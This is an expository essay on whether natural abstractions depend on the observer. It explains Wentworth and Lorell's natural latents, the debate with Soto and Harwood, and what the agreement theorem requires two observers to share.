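# Are natural abstractions relative to the observer? Scale, interests and available data

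## What natural abstractions are and where the observer enters the definition

A natural abstraction is a compact summary of part of the world that many different minds should find useful because of how the world is built. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that such summaries exist and that a wide variety of minds, human and artificial, converge on them. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), developed the hypothesis and has worked out much of its mathematics with David Lorell. The definitions also rely on facts about the observer, such as what it can measure, although the word "natural" suggests that the world alone selects the concepts. Two observers in the same world might therefore, in principle, arrive at different natural abstractions.

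A gas in a sealed box is the usual example. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and a complete description would give each molecule three numbers for its position and three for its momentum. An engineer who wants to know how hard the gas will push on a piston can ignore nearly all of this. Pressure *P*, volume *V*, temperature *T* and the amount of gas *n* obey the equation *PV* = *nRT*, where *R* is a constant, so any three of them fix the fourth. Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the slides of a talk by Wentworth, shows the contrast with long rows of decimals for the particles, followed by the one short equation.

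The reduction works because each collision between molecules magnifies any small uncertainty about where they are heading. After a short while, their earlier positions no longer help predict their later ones. The total energy remains informative because an isolated box conserves it. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), an informal introduction to the theory, therefore treats average energy as a summary of "all and only" the information in the gas's current state that is relevant to its state at a sufficiently later time.

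### Information at a distance

Generalising from cases like this one, Wentworth defines an abstraction of a thing as the information about it that stays relevant far away from it. *Natural Abstractions*, a long summary and critique of his work by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, illustrates this with a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat has effects, but noise makes them unpredictable by the time they reach the mouse. The mouse has to track the cat's position and direction of travel, which have steadier effects.

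Wentworth defined "far away" in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 episode of the AI research podcast AXRP. He models the world as a causal graph, a network in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. He then draws a boundary around part of the graph, chosen so that the inside can interact with the outside only through the boundary. Statisticians call this a Markov blanket. He draws larger and larger blankets around the first, and "far away" means many blankets out. Physical influences pass only between neighbouring points of spacetime, so the blankets can be nested spheres in spacetime.

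Each blanket receives information about the original patch only through the blanket inside it. The mutual information between patch and blanket (the number of bits that one carries about the other) therefore cannot rise from one blanket to the next one out. Since it also cannot drop below zero, it must level off, and whatever information remains then passes outward almost without loss. Wentworth calls this result the telephone theorem. Only information that passes outward with arbitrarily little loss stays relevant over a long distance, and most of the detail about a patch is lost along the way.

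This definition contains no unit of length. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, remarked that one could pack the blankets tightly or loosely, Wentworth agreed and replied that the theorem concerns only the limit as one moves outward. The definition also leaves the direction open. Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one beaming out an episode of *The Simpsons* and the other beaming out the heart rates of the people inside. The abstraction of the house is then either the episode or the heart rates, depending on which beam the blankets are drawn along. Wentworth accepted this, and mentioned versions of the theory that replace the blankets with any large region of the world that shares information with the house. In those versions, the episode is an abstraction localised to a cone of air.

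### The hypothesis

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims: that many different kinds of minds in our world will converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the abstractions people already use, and that they come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance. The mathematics concerns the third claim. When Filan asked which minds the hypothesis covers, Wentworth said the mathematics did not yet address that. Jenner and colleagues report his working answer as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include evolved animals and trained neural networks.

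According to Jenner and colleagues, convergence means that minds draw on a common, roughly discrete stock of abstractions, and that a general-purpose mind can pick up a missing one once it becomes relevant. A mind need not use every natural abstraction. Someone who has never seen snow, for example, has no concept of it. Discreteness excludes concepts that shade into one another without limit. A rotating gear has a speed of rotation and a temperature, and one could define endless mixtures of the two, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature. Under the hypothesis, minds will track speed and temperature but not the mixtures. Jenner and colleagues caution that values and environment may make slightly different abstractions best for different minds, so the stock will not be perfectly discrete.

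If the hypothesis holds, researchers who examine the internals of a neural network can expect to find representations of concepts they already have. But if an AI's concepts depend heavily on its own sensors, speed or tasks, they may find structure that no human word describes.

### Entropy, conditional independence and latents

The current form of the theory replaces "relevant far away" with two conditions on probabilities, both stated using information theory. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its flips are easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains, on average, after seeing *X*. When it is zero, *X* determines *Y*.

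Two flips of a coin can illustrate conditional independence. If the coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely beforehand, the flips are not independent for someone who watches them. A head on the first flip is evidence of a bias towards heads, so it raises the probability of a second head from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the observer learns the bias, the first flip no longer helps them predict the second, so the flips are independent given the bias.

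The bias is a latent, a variable that an observer does not measure directly but includes in its model to explain the variables it does measure, called the observables and written *X*. Different observers can explain the same observables with different latents. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die and Bob models them with a large and complicated neural network, yet they agree on the odds of every bet. *Natural Latents: The Math* treats the frequencies of the observables as a fact about the world and a latent as something that an agent adds to them. In its formalism, a rule for assigning probabilities to the latent's values, given the observables, defines the latent completely.

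### Mediation, redundancy and natural latents

The theory next requires a split: a division of the observables into parts *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, which one usually pictures as far apart in space or time. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state the two conditions over these parts. The first is mediation, which a latent Λ satisfies if the parts are independent given Λ. For two parts,

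$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\; P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$$

The latent then contains all the information that the parts share. Redundancy requires that one can work out the latent from any single part, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

Real cases meet these conditions only approximately, and the definitions allow for that. Approximate redundancy means that *H*(Λ|*X*ᵢ) is at most a small number ε for every part. Approximate mediation puts a similar limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one that treats the parts as independent given Λ. That divergence measures, again in bits, how wrong the independence assumption is.

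*Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives a simple example. Alice draws random green and purple lines on paper, erases the purple lines from a copy and sends the copy to Bob, who adds his own random purple lines. Given the green lines, nothing else in Alice's picture helps predict Bob's, so the green lines mediate between the pictures. The green lines are also redundant, because each picture contains all of them. Mediation ensures that the summary includes everything the pictures share, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else.

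Either condition alone is easy to meet. The exact state of every molecule in one chunk of gas trivially mediates between that chunk and another, but it includes a great deal that can't be learned from the other chunk. The answer to "is the gas hotter than 50 °C?" is redundant, since you can get it from a thermometer in either chunk, but it leaves out most of what the chunks have in common.

Often no natural latent exists. One example is three flips of a coin of unknown bias, with each flip treated as a part. The bias mediates, because the flips are independent given the bias, but it cannot be read off a single flip. No other latent works either. Redundancy requires that each flip alone determine the latent, and a flip has only two outcomes, so the latent would have to be either a constant or equivalent to that flip. A constant does not mediate, because the flips are not independent. A single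 flip, say the first, fails because the other two do not determine it, and they remain correlated once it is known.

With 1,000 flips split into two batches of 500, the bias becomes a natural latent to a good approximation, because either batch gives a decent estimate of it and the batches are independent given its value. Only the amount of data and the way it is divided have changed, not the coin. Wentworth and Lorell work through a related case, with two batches of 1,000 flips and all biases equally likely. If Carol knows one batch and has to guess the median flip of the other (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), her remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. This uncertainty comes mainly from coins whose bias is close to one half.

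*Natural Latents: The Math* uses a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that one can recover the latent after ignoring any one part. By that standard, the bias is also natural over individual flips if there are enough of them. But the guarantee is poor, because the bound on the error grows with the number of parts.

Temperature is the standard physical example. In a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, consider several well-separated chunks, each small but still containing very many molecules. Any one chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and all the estimates agree, which is redundancy. Given the temperature, the exact motions in one chunk carry almost no information about the exact motions in another, which is mediation. Mediation would fail for adjacent chunks because molecules near a shared border push on each other directly.

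If the gas is in a working piston, where heat and molecules can enter and leave, temperature alone no longer accounts for everything the chunks share. The natural latent is then temperature, pressure and number density (molecules per unit of volume) together, although any two of these determine the third. They also vary over time, so they form a natural latent only across chunks at the same moment.

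### The observer's vantage point

To apply these definitions, one has to supply a set of observables and a split, and decide what to leave out. An observer's vantage point consists of its sensors, split, timescale, questions and computing resources. Soto, Harwood and Wentworth disagree about how much differences between vantage points matter. It is easier to set out where each part of a vantage point enters the definition.

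Sensors determine the observables, *X*. Both conditions refer to a probability distribution over *X*, which excludes any quantity that no sensor registers, directly or through its effects. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about translating latents between two agents assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the same *X*, though each may also observe other things.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates the effect of the split with two pistons of equal radius that push against each other, each holding gas with its own temperature and density. Near equilibrium the pressures match. If an observer takes the two pistons as the two parts, the natural latent is pressure alone. It is temperature, pressure and density together if the parts are separate chunks of gas inside one piston. The same source describes the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their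 neighbours. When the magnets interact strongly, large chunks far apart have a natural latent, which is the direction most of the magnets point. Single magnets have none, because neighbours influence one another in ways that the overall direction does not capture. Many choices of distant chunks give approximately the same latent.

When the parts are states of one system at different times, the observer's timescale sets the gap between them. Two snapshots of a gas taken a trillionth of a second apart share nearly every molecule's position and velocity, but snapshots taken a second apart share little beyond the conserved quantities. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general pattern for a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. If one component of the state almost certainly stays fixed over *T* steps while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled, the fixed component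 is an approximate natural latent between the start and step *T*. Which component stays fixed can depend on *T*. For example, the heat of a cup of coffee is nearly constant over ten seconds, but not over ten hours.

An observer's questions, the quantities it wants to know or control, matter because a summary is useful only for some purpose. Jenner and colleagues say that which abstractions are useful depends on what one needs to predict. They add that most minds need to predict similar things, because few influences travel far enough to be predictable. In the story of the two pictures, an onlooker who doesn't know what she will need to predict about Bob's picture should remember all the green lines. If she knew that every question would concern the top left corner, she could forget most of the lines.

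An observer's computing resources limit how much of a summary it can find, store and use. An observer with unlimited memory could keep Alice's whole picture and would not need to separate green from purple. Limited memory is a reason to prefer the smallest sufficient summary, but some natural latents are still too large for a person to hold in mind. For example, the general properties of dogs include a typical dog genome of about 1.2 gigabytes. No one holds all of that in mind, yet people reason about dogs as if some such set of common properties existed. Jenner and colleagues allow that larger minds may track things in more detail than humans can.

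## The argument that natural abstractions depend on the observer, and the replies

Martín Soto, an AI alignment researcher, made the case for observer-dependence to Wentworth in a conversation he published in February 2024. He asked whether anyone had written up the idea that natural abstractions depend on an observer's goals. He suggested that people find pressure useful because they are large-scale patterns themselves and care about other large-scale patterns. Someone who cared only about the exact position of one gas molecule would have no use for pressure.

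Wentworth had no write-up to offer, and he thought the example failed. Suppose the observer has data on the gas now and wants to predict where the molecule will be later. The molecule's position is part of the later state of the gas, so pressure, temperature and volume summarise whatever the observer can learn about it from the data, just as they do for the rest of that state. He allowed an exception for an observer that wants only the tenth most significant bit of the position, because no data will improve on its initial guess and it therefore needs no summary.

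Soto didn't accept this. A gas has an enormous number of microstates, each an exact arrangement of all its molecules, and any observer has to group them, which is called coarse-graining. Grouping the microstates by pressure gives one coarse-graining, and grouping them by the location of a chosen molecule gives another. The two are almost unrelated, because the molecules are interchangeable. The probability that the chosen molecule is in the left half of the box is one half whether the pressure is high or low, so tracking the pressure doesn't help an observer who wants to know which half it is in.

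Wentworth and Soto are both right about the gas, because a summary can be sufficient for a question even if most of it is irrelevant to that question. Wentworth argues that once the observer knows the pressure, temperature and volume, the rest of its data add nothing to the forecast. Soto argues that the observer needs only the volume, which limits how far the molecule could have strayed.

In his next reply, Wentworth turned from the observer's goals to its sensors. He said observers don't choose which macrostates (groups of microstates) they track, because their observations determine what they can tell apart. No real instrument is infinitely precise, and chaos soon makes the fine detail useless for prediction, so an observer would need extremely precise initial measurements to follow one molecule for any length of time. The observer is left with pressure, volume and temperature, and can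 only choose to discard some of that information.

Soto accepted this and concluded that pressure, volume and temperature are natural for people because they preserve nearly all the information in the coarse-grainings that human sensors can track. An observer with other sensors can track different coarse-grainings, and so may have different natural abstractions. If naturalness means being a good summary for some particular variable, the abstractions also depend on the observer's goals. Soto added that evolved creatures should mostly want things they can detect, since a drive to control something undetectable would serve no purpose. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

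Yet in *The Plan* (2025), his latest yearly account of his research, Wentworth still holds that energy, particle number and volume summarise the gas for a human, an alien or a superintelligence alike. The two positions are compatible because his argument assumes that the observer has some uncertainty about the initial state, and he thinks that even a superintelligence would. Natural abstractions then depend on sensors by definition, but no realistic sensor is good enough to change which quantities summarise a gas. The translation theorem in *Natural Latents* can't settle whether the same holds for other parts of the world, since it assumes shared observables and predictions.

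### Harwood's four conditions

Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) goes further than Soto. He thinks that when two minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. To show this, he imagines pairs of minds that fail to share an abstraction and asks whether a defender of the hypothesis would count the failure against it. He expects the defender to say no each time, with an excuse that adds a condition to the hypothesis.

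Two otherwise identical systems explore the same world, one through a colour camera and one through a black-and-white camera. Only the system with the colour camera forms the concept "blue". No one would call this a refutation of the natural abstraction hypothesis, so the hypothesis must require similar sensors. It must also require similar environments. Someone from the isolated North Sentinel Island presumably has no concept of a laptop computer, but only because he has never come across one. If he moved to a city, worked as a programmer, used a laptop ten hours a day and still lacked the concept, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

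Harwood's third condition is that minds face similar constraints and selection pressures. A tarantula would not acquire the concept "Bulgaria" from lectures on Bulgarian history, because its brain isn't capable of it. His last condition is that minds have similar goals. Honeybees have a dance for flowers some 40 metres away, a concept most people lack because they have no use for it. Bees also differ from people in their senses and brains, so Harwood isolates the effect of goals with an imaginary game. Two identical systems recolour the same grid of pixels to match different targets, and he expects them to divide the grid into different regions.

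A defender might reply that people can learn what the bee dance means from a short description, and that this is convergence between two very different kinds of mind. Harwood answers that people learn it only if they set out to understand bees, and that even those who did needed years of study. He objects to calling this natural convergence.

With all four conditions included, the hypothesis is that a wide variety of minds will converge if they have similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals, which leaves little room for variety. Harwood thinks this comes dangerously close to what he calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, which predicts convergence only between minds that are identical in every respect.

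Harwood also considers ways to rescue the hypothesis without the conditions. A defender could claim only that *some* natural abstractions exist. Harwood would then ask for an example, and he expects that for any example he could construct a mind that lacks it by changing the mind's sensors or goals. Alex Altair suggested to him that similarity could be quantified. On this view, small changes to an agent's goals would change its abstractions only slightly, and only an exponentially different goal would change them a great deal. Harwood found this promising but knew of no work on it.

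Another option is to hold that the world has an objectively best set of abstractions without claiming that minds converge on it. General relativity may be the correct account of gravity, but an intelligent agent might never need it, or might live before anyone had invented the mathematics. Harwood says that to show that minds do converge on the objectively best set, someone would have to prove that it is also the most useful one. The proof might show, for example, that an agent does no better than chance at achieving goals that can't be stated in terms of those abstractions.

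### Wentworth's replies

Replying to Harwood in the comments, Wentworth accepted that minds must deal with mostly the same environment but rejected the other conditions. He argued that sensors can differ, although the more they differ, the more capable the minds must be before they converge. People cannot see infrared, ultraviolet, microwaves or radio waves, yet all of these became useful abstractions as human capabilities grew. He argued that goals and constraints can differ too, as long as they reward fairly general-purpose capabilities and the mind actually achieves those capabilities.

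Wentworth's proviso differs from Harwood's conditions in requiring each mind to be capable rather than requiring two minds to resemble each other. Two very capable minds could have little else in common.

His replies rely on the hypothesis's existing claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set. He says that the environment determines this set, and that a fully general agent must be able to use nearly all of it, while a narrower or weaker agent uses a subset. The subsets of weak agents overlap more when the agents have similar sensors or goals, but even without that overlap, their concepts should come from the set rather than from a continuum.

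Harwood tested his understanding of this on an agent that wants particular atoms in exact positions. He asked whether the universe would force even this agent to use natural abstractions or else fail. Wentworth agreed with most of his restatement but not with the word "force". An agent could reason correctly without natural abstractions, for instance by simulating the world at the quantum level, but it might need exponentially more computation or data. An agent could also adopt concepts that don't fit the world, but then its predictions would be wrong. Wentworth thinks that reasoning both correctly and efficiently requires natural abstractions.

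One commenter suggested a softer version in which naturalness is a matter of degree. Some abstractions take less effort to use than others, and those that take little effort for one agent tend to take little for other agents too. The strong hypothesis would add that the effort required changes in sharp steps, with few intermediate cases. Wentworth did not put it this way, but the softer version is easier to test because the effort that different abstractions require can be compared.

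Wentworth's replies claim that the world fixes the set of natural abstractions, that which part of the set an observer uses depends on its circumstances, and that any capable observer can acquire the rest. Harwood's examples mostly show that observers use different parts, which Wentworth never denied. One can accept that and still doubt that there is a single set, or that every capable observer can acquire all of it.

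### Does the world fix the set?

Even if the set of natural abstractions is fixed, much can still be a matter of convention. One commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* noted that if human cultures developed again, they would probably not arrive at the metre. Past cultures have used yards, cubits and stadia. But these new cultures would all have the concept of distance and would agree that trees are taller than grass. On this view, distance belongs to the fixed set, and only the unit is a convention.

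Soto doubts that even distance or pressure comes from the world alone. In *Why does generalization work*, an essay also from February 2024, he argues that the usual reasons for calling pressure natural are circular. One reason is that pressure can be derived from temperature, and another is that it helps predict whether a person could survive in the room. Each assumes another large-scale variable that the observer already tracks or cares about. Soto says nobody could explain why pressure is important from the microstates alone. People can easily measure pressure, and it can easily kill them. He thinks both are true because the coarse-graining that defines a living person shares a lot of information with the one that defines pressure. The exact position of an electron is hard to measure and almost never decides whether someone lives. A different sort of observer might find plenty of regularity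 in a universe that looks like noise to people.

One could try to escape the circle by calling an abstraction natural if it carries information about a great many other variables, whether or not anyone cares about them. Soto replies that this fails for a combinatorial reason. Suppose a world has four equally likely microstates. Pressure is high in states 1 and 2 and low in states 3 and 4, while a rival variable groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Swapping the labels 2 and 3 in any coarse-graining that carries information about pressure produces one that carries exactly as much information about the rival. Pressure and its rival are therefore informative about equally many variables, so counting those variables can't show that one is more natural than the other.

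Breaking the tie requires physics, specifically how states change over time and what resources it takes to measure them. A commenter on *Why does generalization work* used colour as an example. Visible light runs from about 400 to 800 nanometres, and red is a range of neighbouring wavelengths at the long end. A sensor for red can be crude, because a small error usually leaves it inside the range. If "red" instead meant 505, 780, 402 and other scattered wavelengths, averages would not help, and the sensor would have to measure each wavelength precisely. That precision takes more bits, and physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to handle them. The commenter conceded that some creature might perceive 505 and 780 as neighbours, but saw no particular reason to expect one.

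Soto's observers must also be patterns that persist over time, and another commenter thought that this requirement alone must rule out many coarse-grainings. A third pointed out that one can always find an "observer" in random states by using a big enough lookup table, but that the table might not fit in the universe. Soto replied that any limit on the table's complexity seems arbitrary. That reply is reasonable if the question is what counts as a mind in principle, but it is a weaker reason to expect strange concepts in an AI, because people build AIs out of large-scale components and train them on data from large-scale instruments.

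No one in the discussion had an example of a world with two unrelated families of observers. A commenter asked for a mathematical one, other than the trivial case in which each microstate is a pair of numbers that never affect each other and one family exists in each number. Soto called this the right next question, but he thought it contained a tension no one could resolve. The example requires the two families to be independent, and independence looks like the trivial case under the right description. His argument therefore shows that such worlds are conceivable, but leaves open whether ours is anything like them.

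Wentworth's definition replaces the choice of large-scale variables with a choice about distance. In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project update*, a reader asked whether "near" and "far" take the place of the physicist's "micro" and "macro", and was told that they do. But someone still has to say which parts of the world count as far apart. In the slides for his Topos Institute talk, Wentworth says it is an empirical finding that people can pick chunks of the world whose summaries are small, and that science couldn't work as it does unless this were true fairly often. This is good evidence that useful splits exist, but it doesn't show that all useful splits lead to the same latents, as they approximately do for distant chunks of the Ising model. Something like that would have to hold in general to support the claim that the world fixes the set of latents.

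Soto proposed removing the observer from the definition by calling something natural if it is a good summary on average, over most observers and goals. He admitted that this average would be tricky to define. His combinatorial argument shows that if every possible coarse-graining gets equal weight, the average favours none of them. For it to favour some over others, one has to give more weight to the kinds of observer that physics makes likely, such as those that evolve or that engineers build. Soto also pointed out that the average won't be much use if those observers have very different abstractions. He concluded that the important question is how much their abstractions converge.

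Even if physics fixes most natural abstractions, some concepts look like exceptions. A commenter on *The Plan* argued that "love", "humour" and probably "consciousness" are natural for people because of how human minds work, and are probably less natural for an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher much more pessimistic than Wentworth about alignment, makes a similar distinction. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects much larger differences in concepts that involve the AI's own internals. For example, it might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness is not in the environment. Wentworth could reply that people are part of the environment too, so what they find funny is a fact about the world that an AI can learn. The AI would still have to learn it by studying people, while a person gets much of it from having a human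 mind.

### Which part of the set does an observer use?

Nobody in these exchanges disputes that observers differ in which features they observe. A participant in the discussion of Soto's conversation gave the example of the whitebark pine, which grows as a sprawling shrub in harsh places at high altitude and as an ordinary upright tree where the climate is milder. People who notice only whether a plant is a shrub or a tree don't need the concept of the species, but anyone who observes more features of the same plants needs it to explain what the shrubs and trees have in common.

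The participant who brought up the pine thought it absurd to say that the species isn't a natural abstraction just because most people pay attention to so little. His opponent thought that if most people don't and can't observe something closely, it makes sense to adjust the concepts used in discussion with them to what they can observe. This is close to the dispute between Wentworth and Harwood, in which one side judges a concept by the best data available and the other by the data a given observer has.

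Two observers' concepts can differ more when the set of natural abstractions is larger, and the gas example is misleading because its set is so small. Another participant pointed out that an ideal gas has a single natural summary, no useful levels of description in between, and indistinguishable particles, so almost any goal leads to the same variables. A realistic situation may offer a huge number of equally valid natural abstractions, concerning different observables and at many levels of detail, and an agent with limited resources learns the tiny fraction that serves its goals. Two agents could then take all their concepts from the world's fixed set and still share hardly any. In that case, Wentworth's concession that narrower agents use subsets would be a major one, and the practical value of the hypothesis would depend on whether agents can learn each other's concepts later.

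An agent's final goals may also lead it to form concepts that other agents would not. An example from the same discussion is "kosher animal", a category that hardly anyone outside the religious tradition would form unprompted. An AI that needed to predict what religious Jews eat would have a reason to learn it. People would also have a reason to learn the equivalent category in an AI's goals, but they might not know where to start.

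### Can a capable observer acquire the rest?

Wentworth's case for this begins with uncertainty about the future. An agent often won't find out until late what it has to accomplish, so it benefits from learning abstractions that serve many purposes and staying able to learn others. He told Soto that people have this kind of generality. There are many natural abstractions they don't track, but basically none they couldn't learn if they needed to. He thinks people could, if necessary, learn even the concepts of an AI whose goal concerned some obscure arrangement of molecules.

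Soto supplied a mechanism, and Wentworth accepted it. Human eyes can't detect infrared, but people can build a thermal camera, which converts differences the eye misses into ones it can see. This works because the same laws of physics connect what people can observe directly with what they can't. Someone who uses the camera regularly comes to track heat almost as if they could see it, so the observer's original collection *S* has grown into a larger one, *S*′. Observers who can do this have a reason to keep expanding their collections, because something they couldn't previously detect will sometimes matter to them. Soto's example is a person whose survival depends on the position of an electron. Over time, different observers' collections should become similar, even if they began with different sensors. He expected each observer's starting point to have some lasting influence, but not much.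 He called this expectation of convergence reasonable and said he would like more quantitative arguments for it.

The history of infrared shows that the senses do not strictly limit which concepts people can form. Harwood had offered the extreme case of a deaf-blind person who can only smell, and who would presumably form different abstractions from a sighted person. A commenter replied that deaf-blind people in practice handle the same abstractions as everyone else, and mentioned Tadoma, a method of following speech by touching the speaker's face. But the people in both examples have human brains and could learn from others who already had the concepts. An AI and a person may have neither similar brains nor the ability to learn concepts from each other.

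The most detailed objection came from the participant who had criticised the gas example. He argued that Wentworth conflates two abilities. The first is picking up an abstraction from the world when you need it, in which case your own goal determines what you look at and summarise. The second is understanding an abstraction formed by a different agent, when you don't know that agent's goal and the range of possible goals is vast. If the abstraction is built from simpler ones that you lack, you also have to learn those first, and they may have prerequisites too. An agent with limited time and memory may never learn them all, however natural each one is. Harwood's bees are a mild case, since people took years to work out the bees' dance even though they already understood the flowers and distances it concerns.

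In the same discussion, Wentworth distinguished knowing that a natural latent exists from knowing its value, which answers part of this. For example, the members of a tree species are similar enough to interbreed, so something must carry the information they share. People could work this out long before anyone sequenced a genome, and even after biologists isolated DNA as the carrier, most of a century passed before they could read the sequence. The species' typical sequence is a natural latent because, given the sequence and some general background knowledge, the trees are roughly independent of one another, and a moderate sample of trees is enough to estimate it. Similarly, one can know that pressure, volume and temperature connect the earlier and later states of a gas without having measured any of them.

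Observers can have a concept well before they have the data, which makes it easier to believe that capable observers can acquire each other's concepts. But having a concept in this sense is a smaller achievement. A botanist who knew only that a group of trees shares some hereditary information could not have said what would happen if one gene changed. Observers also still need other concepts first. To suspect that there is a genome at all, they already need the ideas of a species and of inheritance.

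### What would count as a refutation?

Harwood complained that when he told people that many systems don't converge on the same abstractions, they would agree but decline to treat this as evidence against the hypothesis. He asked what would count as evidence against it. Wentworth had already said that one of the most canonical ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to show that generally capable systems in the same environment don't converge when their selection pressures, constraints and goals differ. It would also count against his view if agents used a continuum of abstractions rather than a discrete set. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he describes the extreme form of failure, in which human concepts cannot be faithfully and robustly translated into an AI's internal concepts at all. He gives a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent that Yudkowsky is basically right on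 this issue.

The proviso about capability could make Wentworth's test impossible to fail, because whenever two agents have different concepts, a defender can say that one of them isn't capable enough yet. The test works only if researchers measure capability separately from concepts, for example by how many kinds of task an agent can do and how much computation it uses. The clearest counterexample would be two agents that both do well across the same wide range of tasks, using similar amounts of computation, when neither can translate the other's concepts into its own.

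Harwood's challenge has the opposite defect, because no abstraction could pass it. He asks for one that survives any change to a mind's sensors, constraints or goals. One commenter proposed the counting numbers, and another proposed "atom", "food" and "agent". But Harwood can make the mind as simple as he likes, and a thermostat has no concept of number. The challenge would be fair if he had to keep the mind generally capable while changing everything else. Harwood also describes a proof he would accept instead, showing that agents can succeed at their goals only by using a certain set of abstractions.

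On Soto's view, observer-dependence follows from the definition, so no experiment could overturn it, but experiments could show that it is small. He guesses that it will not get in the way of Wentworth's research in practice, though he calls the question subtle. One reader of the conversation, who also leaned towards expecting convergence, suggested measuring observer-dependence directly by creating a varied population of agents and comparing their abstractions.

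## What the agreement theorem requires two observers to share

The main theorem of *Natural Latents* is the best formal support for the view that different minds can translate each other's concepts. It addresses a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised: two models can make the same testable predictions but have completely different internal structures. So even if Alice and Bob make the same predictions, Alice's concepts may not correspond to anything in Bob's model. Wentworth and Lorell found the extra condition that ensures they do, but their assumptions require Alice and Bob to share several parts of a vantage point.

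### The theorem and its proof

Alice and Bob each have a model of two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. They assign the same probability to every combination of values, and each has a latent that mediates between the parts. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, but she wants to be certain that its value determines the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be certain of this if and only if her latent is natural.

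Naturalness is enough because fixing the value of Bob's latent also fixes the value of Alice's. Bob's latent mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, so they are independent once its value is fixed. Alice's latent is redundant, so one can compute it from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone, and the two answers always match. The answers are also independent, since they come from independent parts. Two quantities that always match can be independent only if neither varies.

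The proof that no weaker condition is enough relies on Bob's freedom to choose an unusual latent. He could choose *X*₁ itself, which mediates trivially because nothing about *X*₁ remains uncertain once he knows it. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of *X*₁. Bob could instead choose *X*₂, so her latent must also be a function of *X*₂. Her latent therefore satisfies redundancy, which together with mediation makes it natural.

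If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent, given Bob's, has a limit:

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Here ε_med is the mediation error of Bob's latent, the number of bits that the two parts still share once he knows it. The redundancy error of Alice's latent, ε_red, counts twice because she might compute it from either part. For Carol's two batches of coin flips, the bias mediates exactly and the median has a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

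It follows that two natural latents over the same parts contain the same information. The theorem also applies to scientific theories. Suppose an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory makes the same predictions and has latents that explain everything connecting the parts. Any natural latent of the old theory over those parts is then a function of the new theory's latents, even if nobody has thought of the new theory yet. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Newtonian gravity and general relativity.

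The theorem shows that Bob has enough information to compute Alice's latent, but not that he uses it. Wentworth and Lorell offer informal arguments that he would tend to. A natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates between the parts, so a system that predicts one part from another through a narrow channel should tend to pass on exactly this information. It is also the largest latent that every part determines, so a system that has to cope with the loss of any one input should tend to track it.

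An observer can also have information without being able to extract it. Jenner, Lang and Chan raised this objection in 2023 against earlier versions of the theory. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A message scrambled by such a function contains all the information in the original, in the information-theoretic sense, but a reader cannot recover the original in practice. If Bob's latent were a scrambled version of Alice's, it would satisfy the theorem, but he would still be unable to translate it into hers. Wentworth agreed entirely and said that the encoding of abstractions had become his main topic. The 2025 theorem still considers only the amount of information, so it puts no limit on how much computation a translation might take.

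The theorem also applies to fewer latents than Wentworth and Lorell had hoped. Their redundancy condition requires each part of the data to determine the latent almost completely. A stochastic latent fails this condition because it has some randomness that the data don't settle. An earlier version of *Natural Latents* allowed stochastic latents, but its guarantees were less satisfying and needed a caveat throughout. Wentworth and Lorell then believed they had proved that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, so they could drop the stochastic kind without losing generality. In an update to the paper, they reported that this proof had a fatal flaw.

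### Agreeing on the split

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob divide the observables in the same way. A world of four cells illustrates what can happen if they don't. Cells *c*₁ and *c*₂ always show the same bit, *A*, and cells *c*₃ and *c*₄ always show another bit, *B*. *A* and *B* are independent fair coin flips.

Alice puts *c*₁ and *c*₃ in one part, and *c*₂ and *c*₄ in the other. Each of her parts then contains a copy of both bits, so the pair (*A*, *B*) is a natural latent with 2 bits of information. Bob puts *c*₁ and *c*₂ together, and *c*₃ and *c*₄ together. His parts are independent of each other, so his only natural latent is a constant. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every pattern the four cells could show, yet Bob's latent gives no information about Alice's. The proof does not apply here because Bob's constant mediates between his parts but not between hers.

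There are seven ways to divide four cells into two parts. Two give (*A*, *B*) and one gives nothing. The other four separate a single cell from the rest and give the bit that cell shows. If each cell is its own part, there is no natural latent. The pair (*A*, *B*) would mediate, but no single cell determines it.

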